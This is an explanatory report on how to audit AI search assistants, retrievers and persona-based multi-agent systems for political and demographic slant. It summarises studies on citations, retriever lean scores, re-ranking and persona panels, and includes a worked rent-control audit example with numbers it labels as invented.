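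Of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, 61 cited left-leaning sites and 20 cited right-leaning ones, so none cited both. There were six sites on each side, but the progressive networks published much more often during the period, so the imbalance doesn't prove that chatbots prefer the left. Dividing the citations by the number of articles each network published would be a fairer comparison.

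NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so an audit that finds labels missing helps advertise its product. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and anyone can check whether an answer contains a given link. The interest matters more for the choices made before counting, such as which sites to call partisan and which prompts to use.

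NPR separately investigated websites of unknown origin that posed as local news and supported Democrats in close House races. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up these sites but Google's products avoided promoting them. Google's Gemini cited partisan sites in 10 of NewsGuard's 24 answers, so Google's products evidently don't avoid all partisan sites.

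It is also easier to interpret how often chatbots cite a type of source when we know how often search engines link to it, since both draw on the same web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a project with NewsGuard, compared the two for media that foreign states control or influence. The AI answers mostly cited these outlets about as often as search engines linked to them.

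A list of partisan sites will miss small sites with no known affiliation, which can be just as influential. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a site about candidates that one man built with teams of AI agents and designed partly for chatbots to read. In *The Washington Post*'s tests, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. If the site gets a candidate's position wrong, the error could reach a great many voters without any partisan intent.

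Allaham and Diakopoulos used Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, to check the pages that four AI search products had cited. It classed about 16% of them as AI-generated, and the share was highest for questions about the environment. Detectors make mistakes, and a machine-written page can be accurate. But several such pages may repeat what one model would have written anyway, so a list of five sources may contain fewer than five independent views.

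### What a list of citations cannot show

Systems don't cite every page they read, so two assistants' citations can differ even when their evidence is the same. For example, both might rely on a government report about the minimum wage, but one might link to the report and the other to a newspaper's summary of it. If the trace includes the pages each assistant opened, the auditor can compare those instead.

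Some answers have no citations at all, and they may cluster on the subjects an auditor most wants to check. In the data of Aral and colleagues, AI Overviews came with references 92% of the time in general but only 50% of the time for queries about Covid. A study that counted links would have missed half the Covid answers. (The sample had only 74 such queries, though the researchers ran them in many countries.)

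Text that a model learned in training leaves no link to its source. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) tested four models on Canadian current events and found that all of them showed knowledge of stories from before their training ended but almost never credited the source. When the models linked to Canadian news sites, the text of the answer rarely named the newsroom that had done the reporting. Counting names in the text would therefore give very different figures from counting links in the same answers.

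A link doesn't prove that the page shaped the text. Xu and Iqbal broke AI Overviews down into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. The Overviews reported good sources about as faithfully as poor ones.

When Grossman and colleagues made their small edits to queries, the Overviews whose sources changed most also tended to change most in wording, with a correlation of 0.62 (1 would be a perfect match). The new sources may have changed the wording, but the edited query went to the model as well as to the search engine, so it could have changed the sources and the wording independently.

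Occasionally, an answer can be traced to one of its cited sources. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained the claim. The source was easy to trace because the result was false. If the Overview had made a true statement that appeared on all the cited pages, nobody could have told from the links which page it came from.

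## Testing the retriever for slant

An answer's citations depend on both the retriever and the model that wrote the answer. To test the retriever alone, an auditor can give it a fixed collection of articles and a query, then save the top results without passing them to a model. Anyone can do this with a downloaded open encoder, and OpenAI sells access to its encoder text-embedding-3-large. A company can test the search component of its own assistant in the same way.

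### The lean score and the paired difference

For a retriever, the lean score covers the top *k* articles that a query *q* returns:

lean(q) = (R − L) / k

R and L are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles.

Suppose an auditor sends two queries about the minimum wage with *k* = 10. The right-leaning wording returns 6 right-leaning articles, 3 left-leaning ones and 1 centrist one, so its score is (6 − 3) / 10 = +0.3. The left-leaning wording returns 4 right-leaning, 5 left-leaning and 1 centrist, which gives −0.1. The paired difference is the first score minus the second:

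Δ = 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4

A positive difference means each wording retrieved more from its own side than the other wording did. The largest possible value is 2.

An auditor learns more about the effect of wording from the difference than from either score alone, because both queries search the same collection. If most of the articles lean right, both scores rise and the difference changes much less. Subtracting the scores also removes some biases unrelated to politics. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compared pairs of documents on 250 queries and found that retrievers gave higher scores to short documents, to those with the relevant sentence near the start, and to those that repeated the query's words. If the right-leaning articles in a collection were shorter, they would rank higher for both wordings. The effect of repeated words doesn't cancel out, since the two wordings use different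 words.

A difference of zero doesn't rule out a one-sided set or a missing view. In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) tested for missing views. They collected the perspectives on each contentious question from surveys and debate websites, then had a language model check which ones the retrieved documents contained. Existing retrievers covered all the perspectives on only 40% of the questions.

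### Six retrievers and a balanced set of articles

Tang and colleagues at Columbia University published the most thorough test of this kind in September 2026. They tested five dense retrievers, which compare vectors, and BM25, a standard keyword method.

The collection of about 17,000 news articles came from AllSides, which groups coverage of the same story by outlets with different leanings. The researchers kept only groups with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, so a shortage on one side couldn't slant the results.

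GPT-5 mini read the centrist article from each of 1,000 groups and listed its frames, such as economics or fairness. It wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning query for each frame, which produced 3,723 pairs. Without a shared frame, one query might have been about inequality and the other about business costs, and the test would have measured a difference in subject. The researchers removed the centrist article from the results and counted a pair only if both queries returned another article about the same story.

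The researchers also used real questions from two Reddit forums, one where people ask liberals questions and one where they ask conservatives. Since anyone can post in either forum, they had two language models classify each poster's politics from the body of the post. They kept 1,327 questions from liberals and 1,225 from conservatives on which the models agreed, and gave the retrievers only the titles. The gap is the average lean score for the conservatives' questions minus the average for the liberals', because these questions don't form pairs.

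| Retriever | Gap, paired queries | Gap, Reddit questions (relevant articles only) |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.195 |

Every retriever returned more articles that shared the asker's lean. All twelve gaps are positive and statistically significant, although Qwen3's gap on Reddit is only barely significant.

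The effect on the paired queries is consistent but small. Replacing one left-leaning article in a list of ten with a right-leaning one changes the lean score by 0.2, so a gap of 0.045 amounts to one such replacement in every four or five pairs, and a gap of 0.023 to one in about nine. An auditor needs many queries to detect gaps this small. BGE-large's result has a margin of error of about 0.011 with 2,422 pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin would be roughly 0.05, wider than any gap in that column.

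The Reddit gaps look much larger partly because the researchers counted only articles that two further language models judged relevant. Only 40% of the lists for Reddit questions contained any such articles, and those lists typically had two. With two articles, changing one from left to right moves the score by a full point. When all ten results were counted, the dense retrievers' gaps were 0.020 to 0.056, and BM25's was too small to distinguish from zero. Applying the same relevance check to the paired queries raised their gaps to between 0.06 and 0.09. Two audits of the same retriever can therefore report very different numbers, and readers can't compare them unless both audits say which articles they counted.

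### Health questions in African American Language

Tang and colleagues also tested whether dialect, which can affect a router's choice of model, affects how well a retriever finds an answer. The retriever searched 112,165 replies from doctors on a website where patients ask about their health. The right answer to each question was the reply the patient had originally received. The retriever scored 1 if it ranked that reply first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and 1/10 if it ranked it tenth.

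Software rewrote each of 4,999 White Mainstream English questions three times, adding features of African American Language. All six retrievers ranked the right reply lower for the rewritten versions. The average loss ranged from 0.023 for Qwen3 to 0.051 for Nemotron. A loss of 0.05 would result if the right reply fell from first to second place for one question in ten.

In some questions, however, the rewriting turned "I" into "she", and it once turned "I'm" into "Shems", so part of the loss probably comes from garbled text. The researchers therefore also compared 647 real questions that a classifier associated with African American Language with 659 in mainstream English. The gaps were larger, from 0.034 to 0.091, and only BGE-large's was not significant. But the two sets of questions came from different patients with different complaints. Words such as "periods" and "baby" were more typical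 of the first set, which suggests that its questions were more often about pregnancy, children or women's health.

Translating the 647 questions into mainstream English helps separate the effect of dialect from the effect of subject. It improved the scores of BGE-large, Nemotron and BM25 by 0.023 to 0.044 but made no measurable difference to Qwen3, Octen or OpenAI's encoder. The evidence that dialect itself causes the gap is therefore much better for the first three retrievers. For the other three, dialect probably explains little of the gap on real questions, unless the translations lost medical details.

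### Is matching the asker's wording just relevance?

Someone who asks what a higher minimum wage would cost small businesses presumably wants articles about those costs, and more of those articles may lean right. On this view, the gap reflects the articles' relevance rather than bias in the retriever.

Tang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap could be explained by vocabulary. They scored each word by how much more often it appeared in one side's queries than in the other's, then added up the scores for each query. They then fitted a line relating each pair's difference in lean to its difference in vocabulary. The line's value at zero vocabulary difference is the remaining gap. For the Reddit questions, they made a similar adjustment using all the top 20 results.

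| Retriever | Paired queries, before | Paired queries, after | Reddit, before | Reddit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.007 (not significant) |
| Qwen3 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.015 (not significant) |
| Nemotron | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Octen | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| OpenAI | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.036 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.002 (not significant) |

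The gaps on the paired queries mostly remain after the adjustment for vocabulary, which the researchers take as evidence that more than vocabulary is involved. BM25's result casts doubt on that. BM25 only matches words, so its whole gap must come from vocabulary, yet 0.038 of its 0.043 remains after the adjustment. The adjustment evidently misses much of vocabulary's effect, perhaps because left-leaning and right-leaning words in the same query cancel out. Vocabulary could therefore also explain some of the gap that remains for the dense retrievers.

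In another check, a simple classifier told left-leaning queries from right-leaning ones by their vectors, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 85%. At most layers of the encoders, the vectors contained more of this information than the words did separately. An encoder can therefore represent a query's politics in a form that could affect the ranking, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the representation causes the gap.

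Retrievers can also favor documents for reasons that have little to do with the asker's words. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) examines whether retrievers choose a document because it contains the answer they have learned to associate with a question. For a query about George Washington's siblings, for example, a sentence that only mentions a well-known sibling might rank above one that identifies another sibling, which would be hard to justify on relevance.

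Even if vocabulary explained the whole gap, the objection would hold only if people's wording showed which side they want to read. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to write a search about the health effects of a food or drink they were unsure about. People who thought it was healthy tended to write searches about benefits (correlation 0.34), but only 8% said they were trying to confirm a belief.

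The researchers then built a search engine that secretly gave some people results for a broader query than the one they had typed. In a study with 770 valid responses about age and thinking ability, people who got the broader results rated them about as useful and relevant as others rated the results for their original query. Studies on caffeine and with an AI chatbot had similar findings. These studies don't prove that the ratings were equal, and people might be less happy with broader results on a partisan subject. But the findings suggest that a retriever can often add other views without frustrating the person who asked.

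The objection is strongest when someone explicitly asks for one side, such as a debater looking for arguments against a higher minimum wage. It is weakest when an assistant has rewritten a neutral question in slanted wording, because the user didn't choose that wording.

### Why the biases don't add up

Testing the retriever alone doesn't reveal how slanted the finished answers will be. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) measured the slant of the retriever, the model and the two together on a scale like the lean score, from −1 (entirely liberal) to +1 (entirely conservative). They used 200 political questions, each with one liberal and one conservative answer to choose from. The retriever passed only the top document to the model, and it scored −0.43 with the document collection they used.

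The table shows five of their six models. The last column gives the retriever score at which they estimate the finished answers would average zero.

| Model | Without a document | With a document | Retriever score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

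Adding a left-leaning retriever to the four left-leaning models made their answers less left-leaning. Each combined score lies between the model's score and the retriever's, which looks more like averaging than adding. But the scores don't always combine this way. In a similar test of whether answers favoured men or women, Llama 8B scored −0.52 towards men on its own and the retriever scored −0.25, but together they scored −0.62.

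Kim and colleagues then trained retrievers with many different slants and found that the result for each model followed a straight line:

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the lean of the finished answers, E is the lean of the retriever, and L is the lean of the model on its own. The sensitivity *s* is how much R changes when E changes, and ε is everything else, such as the quality of the documents. The scores in the table imply that *s* is about 0.6 for Llama 8B and about 1 for Llama 405B, so the larger model followed the documents more closely.

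Even a neutral retriever can change the slant of a model's answers considerably. For Llama 8B, the line gives a score of about −0.24 with a neutral retriever, far from the −0.85 the model scored without a document. An auditor therefore can't calculate the combined system's slant from separate tests of its parts, and needs to test the whole system with at least two retrievers that lean differently.

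The last column implies that the retriever would have to lean right by 0.40 to make Llama 8B's answers balanced, and would then fail a test for neutrality. The correction also depends on the model. A retriever adjusted for Mistral would be badly wrong for Gemma 27B, so an unannounced switch of models could introduce a new slant.

Retraining the retriever in this way had little effect on its accuracy. On a standard measure of whether the top result is relevant, the original retriever scored 0.526, and the versions adjusted for each model's political lean scored between 0.481 and 0.526.

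### Re-ranking to offset the slant

Re-ranking leaves the encoder alone and changes which of its candidates reach the model. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a method called FARO, which works in four steps:

1. Divide the documents into left-leaning and right-leaning ones.
2. Give the model many mixtures of the two in different orders and record the lean of its answers.
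3. Fit a line that estimates how strongly the model responds to a document in each position.
4. For each question, choose from the 20 most relevant candidates, subtracting points from documents that would push the answers further off balance. Try 81 different penalties and keep the most relevant selection whose predicted lean is within 0.1 of zero.

The researchers tried this on 200 political questions with a balanced collection. These are the results when the model received five documents:

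| Model | Lean before | Lean after | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 | +0.04 | 0.999 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37 | +0.08 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.877 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.000 |

A relevance of 1 means the model received the five most relevant candidates, and 0 means it received the five least relevant. Correcting Llama's slant barely reduced relevance. Relevance fell by 12% of the range for Qwen, which had the strongest slant, or by 19% when it received only three documents. Gemma kept its five most relevant documents and hardly changed. It had also refused to answer a third of the questions before the re-ranking, which makes its lean harder to predict.

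Balancing documents about men and women reduced relevance more, to as low as 0.83, because the collection contained far fewer documents about women. Similarly, if a collection has few good articles on one side of the minimum wage debate, re-ranking for balance will promote worse ones.

The lean score ignores the order of the documents, which could affect a model's answer. The method estimated that, on political questions, Llama and Gemma responded most to the documents placed first, while Qwen responded more evenly. An auditor should therefore record the order as well as the score.

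The loss of relevance may be smaller than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues measured relevance with the retriever's own similarity scores, so departing from its ranking could never count as an improvement. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, judged the answers instead. In their method, a small classifier labels each candidate document, and the model receives a fixed quota of two in favour, two against and one neutral, with an instruction to weigh both sides. On 210 contested questions, GPT-5.4 rated the answers' relevance at 4.88 out of 5, compared with 4.72 without the quota and instruction, and their coverage of the arguments at 4.51, compared with 4.00. Two human raters who compared 50 pairs of answers also preferred, on average, the answers produced with the quota and instruction.

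To stress-test the quota, they added accurate but one-sided documents until these made up about 19% of the material on each topic. They scored the answers from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour).

| What the model received | After adding documents in favour | After adding documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five, with the instruction | +0.26 | −0.29 |
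| Five varied documents | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Quota | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Quota, with the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The instruction did little by itself, since it can't supply evidence that the model never received. The third row comes from a common method that avoids documents resembling those already chosen. Compared with the quota, this method let through fewer of the added documents, but the answers on the "against" side remained more slanted. Articles can differ in wording and arguments and still all take the same side.

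The quota depends on correct labels, and in 23% to 30% of the questions the classifier mislabelled at least one of the five documents. The quota also gives each side equal space, which suits the unsettled questions Yang and colleagues chose but would create false balance on settled ones.

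## Testing how personas and agents are chosen

A quota for articles, like the one Yang and colleagues tested, controls which documents a model reads. An orchestrator can also try to include several viewpoints in an answer by assembling a panel of personas or models. If someone asks whether their city should adopt rent control, a legal limit on rents or on how fast they rise, the answer will probably depend on how many tenants and how many landlords are on the panel.

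Orchestrators choose panels in four main ways:

| Source of the panel | What sets the balance of views | Where an auditor can look |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list | The developer | The configuration file |
| A list the model invents for each question | The model and the wording of the prompt | The prompt, and a log of many runs |
| Related documents | Whatever the search found | The documents and the personas drawn from them |
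| Models with known leanings | Whoever trained or labelled the models | The training texts and the labels |

The evidence on all four comes from research prototypes. None of the studies below tested how a commercial assistant picks its personas.

A fixed panel is the easiest to audit. *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a research system whose default panel is Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 merging their drafts. Anyone with the configuration can see which models are on the panel, but can infer little from their names about which views on rent control they will contribute.

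When a model invents the list of personas, the prompt strongly affects who is on it. *Building Persona-Based Agents On Demand* (2026) proposes an orchestrator that analyses each question, writes a persona for each part of the task and merges the results. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that used GPT-4o to invent three people missing from a discussion of a university's sustainability policies. Its prompt required at least one of them to have little interest in sustainability. Without that requirement, the model could have added three more people who were enthusiastic about it. A prompt in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) specifies ten stakeholders in pairs with opposing interests. This guarantees some disagreement, but the model still chooses which disagreements to include.

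### STORM and MoDS: viewpoints from documents

STORM writes Wikipedia-style articles and takes its perspectives from existing ones. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, describe a process that would work like this for rent control:

1. A model lists related topics, perhaps eviction and public housing, and STORM fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles.
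2. The model reads those headings and names five perspectives. STORM adds a sixth, a "basic fact writer".
3. The model simulates an interview from each perspective, with up to five rounds. It plays both the writer who asks and the expert who answers. The expert turns each question into web searches and uses only results that pass a filter for reliability.
4. The model drafts an outline from memory, revises it with the interviews and writes the article section by section.

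When the researchers removed perspectives from STORM but kept the number of questions the same, the average number of different sources it collected fell from about 100 to 54. But GPT-4's outlines scored almost the same on how well their headings matched those of human-written articles, with 92.7 when perspectives were included and 92.4 when they weren't.

More sources don't guarantee a balance of opinion, because STORM's perspectives are mostly areas of interest. One example is an event planner who asks about transport and budgets for an Olympic ceremony. A lawyer, a historian and an architect could all favour rent control and still ask very different questions about it. Seven of the ten experienced Wikipedia editors who reviewed STORM's articles said they sounded "emotional" or "unneutral", a problem Shao and colleagues trace to the web sources. The number of perspectives is also just a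 setting, and *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) ran STORM with three.

*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of documents that somebody has already collected and gives each one its own speaker. A planner reads short extracts from every document and sets the topics, such as rents and new construction. For each topic, a moderator model picks the documents that look relevant and writes a separate question for each. Each document's speaker finds the three passages that best match its question, then lists facts that support "yes" and facts that support "no". These lists form an outline, from which a model writes the summary.

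Summaries cited more of the documents when each document had a separate speaker. On 183 debate questions with about ten documents each, three-paragraph summaries from MoDS cited 87% of the documents. When GPT-4 received all the documents in one prompt, its summaries cited 59%. MoDS also split its citations more evenly between the two sides.

The moderator leaves some documents out. When the researchers removed it and had every speaker respond, the share of documents in the outline rose from 79% to 85% on one set of questions and from 78% to 80% on the other. Each speaker then contributed fewer facts, so the moderator seems to pick documents that contain more information on a topic. An auditor should also check the "yes" and "no" labels, which were right only 80% of the time, and whether the retriever missed any documents, since no speaker can represent those.

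### Modular Pluralism: models trained on different communities

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) replaces personas with separately trained models. The researchers took a small model, Mistral 7B, and trained six versions of it on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning texts from news outlets and social media. A larger main model consults these community models in one of three ways, matching the kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined:

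- To cover the range of views, all six comment on the question and the main model summarises their comments.
- To answer from a requested viewpoint, the main model picks the comment that fits it best and bases its answer on that.
- To match a population, the main model works out how likely each answer is after reading each comment separately, then takes a weighted average.

The weights in the average can decide the result. Suppose the main model's probability of answering "yes" to rent control is 0.8 after a left-leaning comment, 0.5 after a centrist one and 0.2 after a right-leaning one. Equal weights give an average of 0.5, while weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.59. The researchers suggest basing the weights on figures such as party registration, which would suit a national question better than a question for one city's tenants.

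The main model can consult a community model and still leave its comments out of the answer. When the main model summarised the comments, its answer reflected only 51% of them on average, and about a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. The researchers found no significant bias against left, centre or right, but the answers reflected 58% of comments from the social media models and 45% of those from the news models.

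Adding a model to the system had a small effect. A model trained on texts about Asian culture moved the system's answers 5.2% closer to survey results from Japan and India. One trained on texts about African culture moved them 6.7% closer to results from Nigeria and Kenya.

### Who decides which model is neutral

*Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends each question to the models it predicts will be most neutral, chosen from more than 50 open models. The selected models then vote, debate or work as a committee.

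The standard of neutrality comes from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book an Uber and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't reveal this, so "can't be determined" counts as neutral. The researchers gave the models 6,930 such questions and trained the router on which models gave the neutral answer. BBQ therefore defines what counts as neutral, in English and according to American norms. Nobody assessed the models' political views.

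The router's training carried over to new topics. The researchers left out questions about social class and sexual orientation, and about 78% of the models the router picked for those questions still gave the neutral answer, "can't be determined". But that answer is right only when the facts are missing. A router trained this way might favour models that decline to discuss the arguments about rent control.

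The score for the final answers has another weakness. It is

(1 − n)(2s − 1)

where n is the share of neutral answers and s is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. A committee of seven models cut the score for age from 0.25 to 0.10. But a system that always guesses, and follows the stereotype exactly half the time, scores 0, the same as one that always gives the neutral answer. An auditor should ask for n as well as the score.

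A model that is neutral in English may not be neutral in another language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) had 11 models write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral texts fell, and the choice of model for 12%. If a city's tenants speak several languages, testing the chosen model in each one may matter more than choosing the most neutral model.

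### How much a persona changes

Personas change how models answer explicitly political questions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that personas shifted every tested model's results on a political orientation test, and that larger models took a wider range of positions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that longer persona descriptions typically moved larger models further from their usual position.

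Representing what a group would really say is harder. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' feedback on proposed US federal regulations, drawn from 558 cases, with comments people had made. The models gave feedback with and without seven personas, such as an industry representative or a labour union. GPT-5 made 38% of the points that people had made without personas and 60% with them, but the researchers attribute such gains mostly to the personas writing several times as many points. The share of GPT-5's points that any person had also made rose only from 18% to 20%.

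The personas did not correct the models' leanings either. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, four of the five models with personas sided with labour unions least often. The gap remained even when the researchers told models to argue like labour advocates. Only 5% of the models' points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's. GPT-5 mini also argued from experience in less than 1% of its points, against about 6% for people. A simulated landlord may therefore suggest amendments to a rent control law when most real landlords would reject the law entirely.

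### Whether a panel differs as much as people do

Personas played by one model usually vary less than people do, or in different ways. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas and compared their answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 people. In seven of the models, the personas clustered more tightly than the people did, and adding personas did not close the gap. On a separate set of moral questions, a persona's assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers. Rent control is more openly political, so the assigned ideology would probably matter more there.

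*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that where groups of people disagreed more, the matching personas did not reliably disagree more. This is partly because a description reveals little about a person's opinions. Many tenants, for example, oppose rent control. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which persona attributes usually explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements.

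The choice of personas still matters. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested seven models on 100 open-ended questions. Describing a persona's occupation in one sentence produced most of the gain in variety, and adding age, race and other details sometimes reduced it. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives did almost nothing. Yao also split 20 personas at random into groups of five. Between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another, compared with about 30% by chance in a comparison without personas. Two five-member panels from the same model can therefore raise largely different points.

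Letting personas talk to each other can undo much of the variety of opinion they add. In Yao's experiment, personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when they answered separately but by only 15% in a group discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts and opposing positions on news issues, then tracked which important facts remained after three rounds of discussion. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents kept about 30%, while groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents kept 62% to 72%. The agents' final positions also stayed close to the underlying model's own. An orchestrator that merges separate answers avoids the losses caused by discussion, but it can still drop points when it merges them.

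### Testing a five-member panel on rent control

Suppose an auditor has full access to an orchestrator that invents five personas for each question. The test has six steps:

1. Ask the rent control question 20 times and log every persona.
2. Have each persona answer alone, before any discussion. Someone who can't see the roles labels each answer as for, against or mixed.
3. Fix one typical panel, run it 20 times, and repeat those 20 runs to see how much the answers vary by chance.
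4. Replace one member at a time. As a control, reword a member's description without changing the role.
5. Change the speaking order, then the model that acts as moderator.
6. Ask the moderator's model the question with no panel at all.

Suppose the log contains 100 personas: 38 tenants or tenants' organisers, 20 landlords, 19 economists, 16 city planners and 7 others. None is a newcomer looking for a flat, who might gain from lower rents but find fewer flats available. To spot such gaps, the auditor needs a list of affected groups that doesn't come from the model, such as a list of the groups that spoke at the city's public hearings.

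The auditor must label what each persona writes, because its views can differ from what its role suggests. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral agent with the simple description "You are Sam, an American." The neutral agent's views were consistently closer to the Democratic agent's than to the Republican's.

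The typical panel here has a tenant and an organiser in favour, a landlord and an economist against, and a planner with mixed views. If opposition to rent control counts as right-leaning, the panel's lean score is (2 − 2) / 5 = 0. The auditor then scores the arguments in each final answer in the same way. These are invented averages over 20 runs:

| Version | Panel's lean score | Answers' lean score |
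|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 0 | −0.20 |
| Original panel, repeated | 0 | −0.17 |
| Tenant's description reworded | 0 | −0.22 |
| Newcomer with mixed views replaces economist | −0.2 | −0.36 |
| Landlord speaks first | 0 | −0.14 |
| Different moderator | 0 | +0.06 |
| No panel | None | −0.24 |

If single answers typically differ from their average by 0.2, gaps between two rows of less than about 0.12 could easily be due to chance. Replacing the economist and changing the moderator therefore had a real effect, but rewording the tenant and moving the landlord may not have. The rewording check is worth keeping because *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that the format of a persona prompt changes how models portray social groups.

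In the last row, the panel is balanced, yet its answers lean about as much as those the model gives alone. The panel may still have added arguments, so the auditor should also list which arguments appear in the answers given with and without the panel.

Speaking order is worth testing, even though it made no clear difference here. Bandaru and colleagues tried all six orders of their three agents and found that the first speaker influenced the early rounds, but this effect had mostly faded by the closing statements. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model influenced the group's final majority answer more when it spoke first than when it spoke last. Order is therefore more likely to matter if the orchestrator stops the discussion early or takes a vote.

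Developers may choose a moderator for reasons unrelated to balance. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) made the model with the highest leaderboard rank the chair of each panel. Moderators also tend to leave out unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that every model it tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions when summarising public comments.

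An auditor can use a saved record of how answers were merged to see where views were dropped. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a system that saves its notes on the models' answers before writing the final one. It kept 51% of the valuable points that only one model had made, compared with 44% when a model merged the answers directly. In a smaller comparison, its answers scored slightly lower overall.

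An outsider can run the whole test on STORM, whose code is public. With a commercial assistant that hides its panel, only the company can replace a member or change the moderator. An auditor who can get only one thing from the company should ask for the log of personas, because the finished answer won't show who was left off the panel.

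## Locating the step that made an answer one-sided

Suppose an assistant's answers about wages, rents and taxes keep favouring one side. The cause could be the router, the search queries, the retriever, a panel of personas, the answering model, or several of these together. The auditor has to start from the finished answers and work backwards, because testing each part separately won't identify the cause. Kim and colleagues found that a system's slant is not simply the sum of the slants of its parts.

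The auditor first determines what access is available, then writes the questions, asks them, repeats some of them and scores the answers. The auditor then replaces one step of the system and scores the new answers. An auditor who can't replace any step can still show that the answers are one-sided, but can only guess why.

### What each kind of access allows

An API is the interface through which developers' programs use a model. It is one of four kinds of access an auditor might have:

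| Access | What the auditor can change | What the audit can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | The question, the account and a few settings | What users get | The step that caused it |
| API | The model, the system prompt and the search settings | How the model behaves with those settings | Instructions and checks that only the app has |
| Logs | Nothing | Where a source or an argument dropped out | Whether the answer would have changed with it |
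| Internal components | Any step | How much each step contributes | Steps that nobody thought to list |

Logs and internal components usually depend on the company's consent or on a legal right to the data.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that audits mostly test either a bare model or a finished application and overlook the components in between. It also points out that what counts as one component depends on how much the auditor can see. A content filter looks like a single component from outside, but its owner sees a model, filters that run after it and a queue for human review. An outsider's finding about "retrieval" may likewise cover how queries are written, the index, the ranking and the choice of pages to open. The auditor should write down which of these a replacement will change, or the company won't know what to fix.

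The audit should begin in the public app where possible, because that is the version most people use. The auditor can then build a copy of the system from the API or from internal components and check that it scores about the same. If the app averages +0.30 and the copy +0.05, most of the slant comes from something the copy lacks, and the auditor won't find it by replacing steps in the copy.

### Why an API test may not describe the app

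Many researchers test a model through its API, which is easier to automate, and describe the results as findings about the chatbot. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on health questions, argues that the API and the chatbot are different systems. For example, ChatGPT switches on a special health mode when it detects a question about someone's own health. That mode can draw on medical records the user has connected, and a test through the API would miss it.

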